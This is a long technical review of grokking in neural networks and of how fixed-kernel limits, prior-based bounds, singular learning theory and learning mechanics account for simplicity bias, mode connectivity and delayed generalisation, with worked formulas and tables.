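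Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking. Most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked without them, and the linear model of Xu and colleagues groks with plain gradient descent. Mallinar and colleagues (2025) found grokking on modular arithmetic with a method that doesn't use gradient descent.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain why some networks never grok without weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its scores. If the right answer outscores its only rival by $g$, the network gives it probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$. In single precision, a computer rounds $1+e^{-g}$ to 1 once $g$ exceeds about 17. The probability is then exactly 1 and the loss is zero, so the example stops pushing up the score of its right answer. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Weight decay prevents it by keeping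 the scores smaller.

Softmax collapse would help to explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay, although the network in the first grokking experiment grokked without it. But softmax collapse stops learning altogether, so it can't by itself explain learning that succeeds late.

### Delays without weight decay

If nothing penalises large weights, only the training loss can keep changing the network, so the loss must stay above zero during the delay, even if training accuracy is perfect or nearly perfect. Two solvable models from 2026 show how this can produce grokking.

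*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* studies a model with one useful feature and $d$ noise features that are unrelated to the label. The useful feature equals $\varepsilon$ times the correct label, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The model multiplies each noise feature by one weight and the useful feature by the product of two weights, $uv$. As in a deep linear network, this product grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows slowly at first. Meanwhile, the noise weights quickly fit most of the training labels.

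Let $\theta=\varepsilon uv$ be the useful feature's share of the correct output. In units of $1/[2\varepsilon(1-d/n)]$, and starting from $u=v$, it follows approximately

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta\,(1-\beta-\theta), \qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-d/n)}$$

With 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, one unit is 500 steps of ordinary time, and the model reaches 95% test accuracy when $\theta$ is about 0.83. Starting from $\theta=0.01$ without weight decay, it gets there at about $t=3{,}100$ in ordinary time. With $\lambda=0.0001$ it gets there at about 3,900, and with $\lambda=0.001$ it never does. Weight decay therefore lengthens this delay and, if strong enough, prevents generalisation, whereas in ridge regression stronger decay shortens the delay.

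With 360 noise features, the model can't fit all 400 labels exactly using noise alone, and the remaining error drives it to learn the useful feature. With more noise features than examples, the model could fit the labels using noise alone, and its test accuracy would then stay at chance.

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find another source of delay in a linear classifier that computes $w\cdot x+b$. Their loss, like cross-entropy, gets smaller as correct answers become more confident but never reaches zero. The best boundary in their model passes through the origin, so the constant term $b$ should be zero. But late in training, $b$ depends mainly on the examples closest to the boundary. If most of those belong to one class, $b$ moves away from zero, which can lower test accuracy.

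The classifier recovers because $w$ keeps growing while $b$ settles at a fixed value, so the boundary moves back towards the origin. But $w$ grows only like $\log t$, so if $b$ has settled by step 1,000, the boundary's offset at that step doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000.

This also strengthens Varma and colleagues' suggestion that grokking can occur without weight decay because gradient descent itself tends to produce efficient circuits. For linear classifiers on separable data, plain gradient descent turns $w$ towards the direction with the widest margin, which gives the largest correct scores for its norm. It turns very slowly, which fits the long delays in unregularised networks. Nobody has shown that this happens in a transformer that learns modular addition.

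### Shortening the delay

Interventions give a more direct test, because each explanation implies that a different change should speed up generalisation.

The results support the idea that generalisation comes late because good features take time to learn. Song and Ye report that when Pearce and colleagues (2023) gave a network a fixed circular arrangement of the numbers, it generalised immediately. Minegishi and colleagues (2025) took sparse subnetworks from models that had grokked, reset them to their starting weights and trained them again. The subnetworks learned with much less delay, even though resetting had removed the trained features. So part of the delay seems to come from finding which connections to use.

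Neither experiment rules out the efficiency account, because supplying the circle makes the generalising circuit quick to learn. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the delay also disappeared when both circuits were learned equally fast.

Other interventions make memorising harder. Liu and colleagues added dropout to their transformer's decoder, switching off randomly chosen neurons during training. With enough dropout, the network generalised in under 1,000 steps, without the delay. Weight decay on the decoder also helped the transformer, but not the small addition network. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the transformer's much longer input vectors.

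Researchers can also speed up the slow part without knowing what it is. Lee and colleagues (2024) amplified the components of the gradient that change slowly from step to step, and their networks grokked sooner. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026) instead made the network learn at equal speeds along the gradient's main directions. Both methods rely on the gradient already containing a useful but weak signal during the delay. That fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the rotation algorithm grows long before test accuracy rises.

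### Predicting which networks grok

Song and Ye predict that consistent grokking begins at the network size where memorising random labels takes as long as generalising. Across ten primes, the predictions put the observed sizes in almost the right order (rank correlation 0.988), but they were too high, typically by about 48%. The error also changed with the training settings and the task, so the method needs recalibrating for each new setup. There were too few usable comparisons to judge the predictions for different network depths and starting scales.

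Their formulas also gave only an approximate upper limit for consistent grokking. The estimate was a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193, but five cases were above it, at the primes 173, 181 and 191.

The prediction is only partly independent of the result. The time to memorise comes from a separate experiment, but the time to generalise comes from the same kind of training run, on the same task, as the delay Song and Ye want to predict. The high correlation mainly supports the claim that networks memorise random labels and real training answers at related speeds. It doesn't explain why generalising takes as long as it does, and Song and Ye's simplified theory doesn't reproduce how that time changes with the prime and the size of the network.

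### Slow growth and slow decay

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network could first fit its data lazily with unsuitable features, then gradually build a better representation. Weight decay could then remove the memorised answers because the new circuit is more efficient. The phases that Nanda and colleagues observed look much like this. The explanations conflict only if one is taken to be necessary for every delay, and the solvable models show that neither feature learning nor weight decay is.

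In all of these examples, one part of the model fits the training data quickly while another part that matters for new data changes slowly. In ridge regression, useless weights that start large have to decay, whereas in *Statistical Vignettes* and in Varma and colleagues' simulation, a useful component that starts small has to grow.

One way to distinguish these is to increase weight decay, which speeds up decay but can hold back growth. Truong and colleagues' experiments show both effects in the same network. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the average time to generalise from 12,700 steps to 2,100. At 2, only three of ten networks generalised, after an average of more than 43,000 steps, and at 5 none did.

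At the other extreme, none of their networks with a weight decay of 0.01 generalised before the researchers stopped training at 15,000 steps. The researchers concluded that decay this weak leaves no norm gap to drive grokking. But if the time needed is inversely proportional to weight decay, as their law roughly implies, these networks would have needed about 127,000 steps.

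## Does grokking occur outside small arithmetic tasks?

Most of the evidence on grokking comes from addition tables and similar data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) calls grokking an edge case, a phenomenon that challenges intuitions but hardly appears in practical uses of deep learning. If this is right, we could explain grokking perfectly and still learn little about the networks people use.

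### The edge-case objection

Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that experimenters mostly see grokking on small algorithmic data sets, and that it generally weakens as the data set grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by starting training with greatly enlarged weights, but attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic tasks have failed. They add that grokking looks striking partly because researchers plot accuracy, and that plots of the loss are less striking.

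The point about accuracy is the weakest, since a threshold can sharpen the late rise but can't create the delay. The other points have held up better. Grokking is limited even on modular arithmetic, where Manir and Rupa found that it needs a narrow range of weight decay, and Song and Ye got inconsistent results on their largest tables. Xu and colleagues found grokking in linear regression, which involves no such table, but they too needed carefully chosen settings.

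*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) warns against drawing conclusions from single runs. In its experiments on networks with about 12,000 weights, individual runs suggested three results, including that training on a GPU suppresses grokking. Repeating the runs with different random seeds refuted all three. This matters for large models because people rarely train them more than once.

### Narrow hypotheses and broad theories

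Jeffares and van der Schaar also object that researchers explain such phenomena with narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which are built after the fact to fit a single phenomenon and have no reliable implications for anything else. As a parody, they round a network's weights and count the prime numbers among them. In one published example of grokking and one of double descent, this count closely tracks test performance. One could therefore propose that training favours prime weights, but nobody should expect to improve a network by adjusting how many primes it contains.

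A broad theory of deep learning explains some general aspect of it, such as how performance changes with model size. Strange phenomena are useful for testing such a theory. For example, double descent contradicted the textbook view that test error only gets worse once a model is too large, which is relevant to deciding whether to train a larger one.

They don't want researchers to abandon grokking, because it takes few resources to study and provides extreme cases that can refute general beliefs. They credit it with prompting better progress measures and a more numerically stable softmax. They concede that judging an explanation's breadth is partly subjective, but they reasonably expect an explanation to predict something outside the setting where it was developed.

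### Four sets of reported cases

Several groups have reported grokking, or something like it, in more ordinary tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (*Omnigrok*, 2022) used images, film reviews and molecules. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, 2024) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) trained transformers to combine two facts. Li, Fan and Zhou (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025) examined a language model's pretraining, its main training on a huge body of text.

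The same four questions apply to each case:

| Case | Training data fitted first? | Delay | Measure of success | Unusual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Yes | Long | Test accuracy | 1,000 images, enlarged starting weights |
| Film reviews | Yes, within about 100 steps | Improvement starts at about 1,000 steps | Test accuracy | 1,000 reviews, starting weights 6 times the usual size |
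| Molecules | Yes | Test loss drops at about 10,000 steps | Test loss | 200 molecules, starting weights 3 times the usual size |
| Adversarial examples | Yes, and ordinary test accuracy also rises early | Improvement runs from about 10,000 to 200,000 steps | Accuracy on altered test images | No batch normalisation |
| Two-step reasoning | Yes, by 14,000 steps | About 50 times as long as fitting | Test accuracy | Invented facts, over 1,000 passes |
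| Language-model pretraining | Only some texts, by a loose criterion | Varies between groups of texts | Benchmark accuracy after fine-tuning | None in training, but heavy sorting afterwards |

### Images, reviews and molecules

On balance, the *Omnigrok* experiments support the objection. None of the three tasks showed delayed generalization when the starting weights were the usual size. Enlarging the weights could no longer produce a delay when the full set of reviews or molecules was used, because training and test error then depended on the size of the weights in much the same way.

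For the digits, Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. *Grokfast* (2024) multiplied the starting weights by eight for the same experiment. In an earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues also lowered the accuracy that counted as success from 95% to 60%.

Their explanation of why arithmetic is different is more useful than the demonstrations. On handwritten digits, a network with a poor representation can still classify about 95% of the test images correctly, and one with a good representation gets nearly 100%. On modular addition, a network with a poor representation does no better than chance. Improving the representation late in training therefore raises test accuracy far more on arithmetic than on images.

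### Late gains in robustness

Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without enlarging the starting weights, and kept testing it on images altered to make it fail. Its accuracy on the altered images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it almost matched its accuracy on ordinary test images. They saw similar late gains in other convolutional networks and in a small language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's writing.

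To find out what was changing, they counted the neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each data point. This count rose while the network was fitting its training data and later fell, as the places where neurons switch moved away from the data and towards the boundaries between classes. The fall came before the gain in robustness. It left larger regions around the training images in which the network is linear, which earlier work had linked to robustness.

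But ordinary test accuracy rose early in these networks, so this isn't grokking in the usual sense. Humayun and colleagues looked for another set of examples on which a delay would appear, and if researchers try enough measures, one will probably improve late. Batch normalisation, which standard ResNets include, also removed or greatly postponed the late gain. The experiments do show that a network can keep changing in useful ways after its test accuracy has levelled off, as Jeffares and van der Schaar accept.

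(More data didn't weaken this effect. It made the gain in robustness come sooner, unless the labels were random, in which case the network reorganised itself later.)

### Combining two facts

The two-step reasoning experiment is the best example outside arithmetic. Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Combining two such facts gives an inferred fact, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and many of the inferred ones, then tested it on other inferred facts.

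By the time the network had fitted its training data, its test accuracy had never exceeded 9.2%, but it later became nearly perfect. The architecture and optimiser were standard, but training involved unusually many passes over the data. At the batch size used, the network took about 23 passes to fit the data and more than 1,000 to generalise.

The delay depended on the ratio $\phi$ of inferred facts to single facts in the training data. It was long at $\phi=7.2$, but at $\phi=18$ the network reached 96.7% test accuracy before it finished fitting the training set. Adding more entities while keeping $\phi$ fixed made no difference. So whether grokking weakens as data grow depends on what the extra data contain.

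Wang and colleagues explain this by circuit efficiency. A network that memorises has to store $1+\phi$ facts for each single fact, counting the single fact itself and the inferred ones. A network that chains facts has to store each single fact at most twice, once as a first step and once as a second. Regardless of the number of entities, the memorising network stores 8.2 facts per single fact at $\phi=7.2$ and 19 at $\phi=18$, while the chaining network stores at most 2.

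What the network learned was narrower than the general rule. Wang and colleagues had kept 5% of the single facts out of every training chain, and the network never learned to chain these, even after two million steps. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, and nothing in training had led it to store the excluded facts in the upper layers. (On a different task, comparing two entities, it did generalise to excluded facts.)

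He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, used transformers that share weights between layers, so one stored copy of a fact can be used in both steps of the reasoning. These networks learned to chain the excluded facts, but this took a million training steps to stabilise, ten times as long as fitting the training data. The researchers then added training questions that used each excluded fact in both positions. The network now answered the test questions within 300,000 training steps, and it still worked out the intermediate entity (Michelle, in the example) in its middle layers.

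The extra questions make the test easier, since the network has now practised with every fact. Still, the result suggests that this mechanism can form without a long wait. He and colleagues argue that the network establishes the reasoning path early, and that grokking gradually connects more of the memorised facts to it.

A late rise in test accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule. In a third version, the extra questions used the excluded facts only as the second step. Test accuracy again rose late, but the network no longer reached its answers through the intermediate entity. When later given new facts, it memorised them but failed to combine them with old ones.

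In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tested for grokking on questions based on Wikipedia, using a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. The original data had only about one inferred fact for every two single facts. They estimated that even slow generalisation needs at least about 3.6 inferred facts per single fact, so they used a language model to generate more facts and chains of facts. They report accuracy of up to 95–100%, and found that even false synthetic facts could help. But they had rebalanced the data to produce grokking, and most real collections of facts are too sparse to reach the required ratio without such additions.

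### Why a single pass leaves little room

Developers usually train language models on most of their text only once, or nearly so. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps and $x_{t+1}$ the next example. If the examples are independent draws from one source, the weights can't yet contain anything specific to $x_{t+1}$, so

$$\text{average of } \ell(x_{t+1};\theta_t) = L_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)$$

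where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new examples. During a single pass, the training loss on each fresh batch is therefore an estimate of the test loss. The classic pattern needs the first to be near zero while the second stays high, and that requires the network to meet the same examples again.

A large corpus is also too big to memorise. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of copying in a language model with 162 million weights, trained on 40 billion tokens. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured, such a model could store about 127 million bits, or one bit for every 315 tokens. (Their figure comes from tiny transformers, so this is only a rough guide.)

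*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the loss landscape. Grokking requires many weight settings that have a low loss on the training data but a high loss on held-out data. As the training data carry more information, the low-loss regions for training and held-out data shrink and align, and grokking becomes impossible once they coincide.

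There are exceptions, because real corpora contain duplicates and fine-tuning often repeats a small data set many times. The equation also covers only new text from the same source, so accuracy on a benchmark of a different kind can still rise late.

### Local grokking in pretraining

Li and colleagues looked for such late rises in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with seven billion weights. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts settles and the model starts to answer related benchmark questions reliably only later. The timing differs between groups, and texts that the model fits later tend to have longer delays. They found no global grokking, in which the model would memorise most of its data and later improve on most tests at once.

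The criterion for "memorised" is much weaker here than in the arithmetic experiments. A text counts as memorised once its loss falls below a cut-off and stays within 0.05 of its final value. For the chemistry texts, Li and colleagues tried cut-offs between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a network that has memorised an addition table gives the right answer a probability of nearly 100%. A text can pass this test before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that earlier work might have called such cases generalisation.

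Another problem is that Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the point after which the model's answers stayed correct, so every group is bound to show a jump at that point. They matched these groups to groups of training texts with similar content. They concentrated on texts that the model had fitted early, which leaves more time for a delay to appear. A delay between fitting the texts and answering the matched questions correctly is evidence of grokking only if it differs from the delay for texts and questions paired at random.

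They also tracked the route that each text takes through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes of related texts became more similar. This similarity had an absolute correlation of at least 0.93 with benchmark accuracy, and the relationship was much more consistent than that between training loss and accuracy. However, the correlations used at most ten points, all from one training run, and anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with rising accuracy. The changing routes are better evidence that the model keeps reorganising itself than that it groks.

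### Carrying the result over to large models

Some researchers hope that grokking could help when training text runs out, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting it to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training for much longer on the same data might take a model past the point where it stops improving. In an experiment by Wang et al., however, generalisation took over 1,000 passes through a small, closed set of facts, and it came quickly only when that set was rich in worked combinations. He et al. describe a choice between data and computing power. If developers can supply enough combined examples, they can stop training once the model has fitted them.

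*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because its experiments trained language models on reused data. Performance peaked, declined and then rose again. The paper calls this "reminiscent of" grokking, but the pattern looks more like double descent.

A classic grokking delay is therefore plausible in a large model mainly when it trains repeatedly on a small data set that follows a rule, as it might during fine-tuning. For ordinary pretraining, the small experiments support the weaker conclusion that a model can keep changing while its training loss is flat, so developers have to directly measure the abilities they care about.

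## What each finding requires of a theory

A theory derives a finding if someone who knows the architecture, the data and the training settings could use it to predict the result before running the experiment. A theory merely accommodates a finding if it fits the result but would have fitted the opposite result too. Almost any theory can accommodate simplicity bias, mode connectivity and grokking when they are stated loosely, but the experiments are detailed enough to set stricter requirements.

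### Three requirements that a theory can fail

For simplicity bias, a theory should derive which measure of simplicity a network favours and how that measure changes with the architecture and the optimiser. A theory that networks prefer short programs fails on parity. A very short program computes parity, but Paren's transformer, given 2,400 examples, memorised them instead of learning the rule. A theory that gives every optimiser the same preference fails on the translation task of Dragutinović and colleagues, where SGD's solution worked on unseen pairings and the simplified Muon's didn't. The theory also has to derive the measure from something other than the network's own learning curves. The predictions of Marty and colleagues are accurate, but they don't meet this requirement because they use those curves.

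For mode connectivity, a theory should derive the height of the loss barrier from the width of the network, the symmetries the experimenters have corrected for, and the number of training steps the two networks share. Predicting that some curved path exists isn't enough, because a search through millions of dimensions usually finds one. Explaining when a straight path has no barrier is a stricter test. For ResNet-20, a theory would have to explain why the barrier disappears when two copies share their first 2,000 steps, and why matching the neurons of separately trained networks removes it only at about 32 times the normal width.

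For grokking, a theory should derive the delay from the share of the data used for training, the weight decay and the initialisation scale, and predict when there is no delay. Xu and colleagues' theorem on ridge regression shows what this could look like, because its lower bound on the time to generalise depends on all three. For example, with a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, making the starting weights ten times as large adds about 11,500 steps to the bound. More data lowers the bound, and with enough data the theorem no longer guarantees any delay.

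Ridge regression is a linear model, though. For transformers, a theory would have to explain why training on a slightly smaller share of a table can make generalisation take several times as long. It would also have to explain why stronger weight decay made Truong and colleagues' networks generalise sooner up to a point, beyond which most never generalised.

### Fixed kernels make a prediction about barriers

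The fixed-kernel limit describes lazy training, in which the network is almost linear in its weights. For gradient descent, it meets the simplicity requirement exactly, because the architecture determines the kernel and the kernel's eigenvalues determine which functions are easy to learn. But kernel models don't learn features, and Simon and colleagues note that these models often overestimate how much data a real network needs.

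The lazy limit also predicts that two copies that start from the same weights should have no barrier between them, however early they separate. If the outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is convex in the outputs, then the loss is convex in the weights, so on the straight line between two solutions it can't rise above the linear interpolation of their losses. Frankle and colleagues found barriers between copies that separated early in every network except their smallest, so the other networks can't have been lazy from the start.

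The prediction may hold later in training. If the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles, copies that separate after that should have no barrier between them, as Frankle and colleagues saw. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are close to linear in their weights during fine-tuning, which would help explain why fine-tuned networks often stay linearly connected to their starting point. This explanation is plausible, but to meet the requirement it would have to predict when the kernel settles.

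The fixed-kernel limit reproduces grokking's delayed generalization in linear models such as the one above. It does not explain grokking on modular addition, because a fixed kernel that treats all the number symbols alike learns that task badly.

### Prior-based bounds take simplicity as an input

Prior-based bounds limit the test error of a function that fits the data and had a large prior weight. They meet a requirement that Zhang and colleagues proposed and Wilson quotes, that any measure of generalisation must give different results for natural and randomised data.

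But the bounds don't predict which functions a network will favour, because they take its weights as an input. They also don't include training time or distances between solutions, so they can't predict barriers or delays. When a network groks, its weights may become easier to compress, which may tighten its bound, but the bounds are equally consistent with this happening at step 1,000 or at step 100,000. The bounds are theorems, so none of the three findings could contradict them.

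### Free energy

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory derives a measure of simplicity from the shape of the loss landscape. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every weight setting $w$ and, after seeing $n$ examples, multiplies it by $e^{-nL(w)}$, where $L$ is the average loss. The sum of these products over a region of weight space measures how probable the region has become. The negative logarithm of this sum is the region's free energy, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

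Only weight settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the best loss in the region contribute much to the total. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how much room there is for them. If the volume of weights with a loss within $\epsilon$ of the best is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$, the total is roughly $e^{-nL}\times n^{-\lambda}$, and therefore

$$\text{free energy} \approx nL + \lambda\ln n$$

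For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the values of $w$ with loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. With loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\frac14$. If $d$ weights each contribute a quadratic term to the loss, $\lambda=d/2$, which is the penalty for complexity in classical statistics. Weights that don't affect the loss add nothing to $\lambda$.

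The learning coefficient avoids one of the problems with flatness. In the two-weight network, solutions that compute the same function differ greatly in curvature, but the learning coefficient is $\frac12$ at all of them, because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays at zero along the curve of solutions.

Now suppose a network has a simple solution with a loss of 0.05 and a coefficient of 5, and a complicated one with a loss of 0 and a coefficient of 50:

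| Examples | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complicated solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84.5 | 345.4 | Simple |
| 8,100 | 450 | 450 | Equal |
| 20,000 | 1,049.5 | 495.2 | Complicated |

The complicated solution becomes more probable than the simple one near $n=8{,}100$. With only 100 more examples, it is almost 90 times as probable. Such a switch is a phase transition in Watanabe's theory.

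*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such switches happen. Its network compresses six inputs, only one of which is on at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them, giving each input a direction in the plane. In one solution, five inputs point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, but a coefficient of 8.5, which is higher because it fixes three more weights. The theory predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, they found the switch between 600 and 700.

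This is a success for the theory because it predicted a number that could have been wrong. However, the formula is exact only for very large $n$, and the paper advises against drawing strong conclusions from the agreement below 400 examples.

### Data size isn't training time

The $n$ in the formula counts examples, not training steps. For each number of examples, the theory gives the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian learner would assign to the solutions, but it doesn't describe how a learner moves from one solution to another. Steps and examples are easy to confuse when every batch contains new examples, because their numbers then grow together. In grokking, the training set is fixed, so $n$ is constant while the network changes.

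Chen and colleagues say that a Bayesian switch between solutions, which occurs as the data size changes, need not come with a switch during training, because, for example, a high barrier may separate the two solutions. They never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the Bayesian switch between those two is the clearest in their experiment. They conjecture only the converse, that whenever training moves from one solution to another, a Bayesian switch between the same two occurs at some data size.

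Grokking does not fit that conjecture easily. In the toy model, each drop in the loss during training came with a rise in the estimated coefficient, as in the free-energy example. In grokking, the memorised solution already has a training loss near zero, so the free energies differ mainly by $(\lambda_{\text{memorised}}-\lambda_{\text{generalising}})\ln n$. If the generalising solution has the lower coefficient, it is more probable at every data size, so there is no switch from one solution to the other as $n$ grows.

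There could still be a critical data size if the memorised solution's coefficient depends on the amount of data. Each fact that a network memorises fixes more directions in weight space and so raises the coefficient, while a rule's coefficient stays the same however many examples it covers. Memorising would then be the more probable solution on small training sets, much as in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiment. But this argument is a sketch, and it would explain the critical data size but not the delay before generalisation.

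In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) also hold that the coefficient determines which solution is preferable and the optimiser determines when the network reaches it. They trained a two-layer network with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy rose, while training accuracy hardly changed. They cite a 2023 hackathon project by Panickssery and Vaintrob that reported similar results.

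The measurements support the ranking better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues derive a coefficient of $K(3p-1)/2$ for a generalising network with $K$ hidden neurons and modulus $p$, and at most $pK/2$ for a memorising one. With 1,024 neurons and $p=53$, these give 80,896 for the generalising solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one, whereas the ranking requires the generalising solution to have the lower coefficient. The two formulas aren't quite comparable, because the one for memorising treats the hidden layer as frozen and so counts fewer weights. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower the generalising coefficient, but the network would have to use no more than 343 of its 1,024 neurons to bring that coefficient below 27,136.

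The estimates also need care. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some estimated coefficients were negative, which is impossible for the true value, although the order of the solutions was still right.

Other papers study how training relates to the Bayesian account. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the late stage of SGD with a type of equation physicists use for particles that spread irregularly. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) examines how far the free energy can be extended to predict when a model will grok. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with added random noise at small learning rates. According to the paper, there is little reason in advance to expect such methods to prefer solutions with low coefficients, but there is growing evidence that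 they do. Its results require smooth activations, so ReLU networks would need a separate theory. Cullen and colleagues still describe a complete theoretical connection between the Bayesian account and SGD as an open problem.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a theory that starts from the training process. Such a theory would predict averages over many weights and examples, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. For now, it is a research programme consisting of solvable models, mathematical limits in which networks become very large, and empirical laws.

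One of its best results concerns the curvature of the loss. During gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature usually rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. In a direction with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta c$, so the distance grows if $c$ is greater than $2/\eta$. The rest of the theory explains why training then moves towards lower curvature instead of diverging. The learning rate therefore helps determine how flat the solution is.

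On simplicity bias, researchers in the programme can derive the order in which deep linear networks learn and how the Muon optimiser changes that order. Simon and colleagues also list results showing that small starting weights, more depth, noisier batches and weight decay all strengthen the bias towards low rank. But they say researchers have characterised simplicity bias precisely only in "highly specific settings", and one of their open questions is whether deep networks minimise any single notion of complexity.

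Theory offers a promising partial explanation of mode connectivity. In very wide networks with rich training, one can describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one. Two runs that draw their starting neurons from the same distribution should then end with nearly the same population, so one could closely match the neurons of the two networks. This would explain why the loss barrier that remains after alignment falls as networks get wider. It doesn't predict how wide a ResNet-20 must be for that barrier to become small.

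Solvable models of grokking disagree about how weight decay affects the delay before generalization. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay in ridge regression but lengthens it in the model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Both derivations are correct, but a theory also needs a way to tell in advance which model applies to a given network, because otherwise it can accommodate either result.

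### The four approaches compared

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends recording, for each theory, what it controls, under which assumptions, and what it leaves out. The table does this for the three requirements:

| Approach | Measure of simplicity | Loss barriers | Grokking delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-kernel limit | Derives it from the architecture, for gradient descent | Derives that copies with the same start have none, which is wrong for most ordinary networks | Derives it for linear models, but can't explain how networks learn modular addition | No feature learning |
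| Prior-based bounds | Accommodate any measure, since the user chooses it | Say nothing | Accommodate a delay of any length | Leave out training |
| Singular learning theory | Derives one for Bayesian learning, with exact values for only a few kinds of network | Says nothing, since the coefficient describes the surroundings of one solution | Ranks the solutions, mainly by measurement, but doesn't derive the delay | A switch with data size need not occur during training |
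| Learning mechanics | Derives it for linear networks, including some effects of the optimiser | Suggests why width helps, but gives no heights | Derives it in several simple models that disagree about weight decay | No rule for choosing between its models |

Learning mechanics comes closest to explaining simplicity bias and grokking, because it is the only one of the four approaches that includes both changing features and the optimiser. As a group, the four are weakest on mode connectivity. The theorems of Nguyen, Zhao, Lin and their colleagues cover more of it than any of these approaches, but they mostly describe the loss landscape and leave out how training moves through it.

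### A finding that every theory accommodates

A result supports one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first. If it has a 90% chance under both, observing it doesn't change the odds between them.

In an online forum exchange, an advocate of singular learning theory said the theory makes it unsurprising that networks with more weights than data succeed. Another participant replied that most potential theories of deep learning can explain this, so it does little to set singular learning theory apart. The advocate agreed, and pointed instead to the theory's quantitative account of phase transitions in toy models. The advocate also said that grokking and mode connectivity seem to fit the theory intuitively, though nobody had shown this rigorously.

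The same objection applies to the three findings when they are stated loosely, because every approach in the table is compatible with networks preferring simple functions in some sense. More specific results are more useful. The barrier between copies trained from the same starting point counts against the fixed-kernel limit, and the switch near 600 examples supports the free-energy formula. Varma and colleagues predicted, and then found, that weight decay hardly affects the critical data size, which supports circuit efficiency.

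### Separating flatness from neural collapse

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to separate neural collapse from flatness as explanations of generalisation. Neural collapse often appears late in the training of classifiers. In the last hidden layer, the examples of each class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Flat solutions also tend to appear late and to generalise well, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Han and colleagues measured relative flatness, which adjusts the curvature for the size of the weights so that rescaling neurons doesn't change the measure.

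In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the classes began to cluster while the network was still memorising, but the solution became flat only when the network began to generalise. Han and colleagues acknowledge that timing alone can't show what causes what, so they also intervened in ordinary training.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for clustering didn't form clusters, but it was as accurate as it was without the penalty. This is strong evidence that a network can generalise without neural collapse.

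When training penalised flatness, test accuracy stayed at about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78% without the penalty, and at about 38% instead of 43% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. When the penalty was removed partway through training, the solutions became flatter and accuracy rose.

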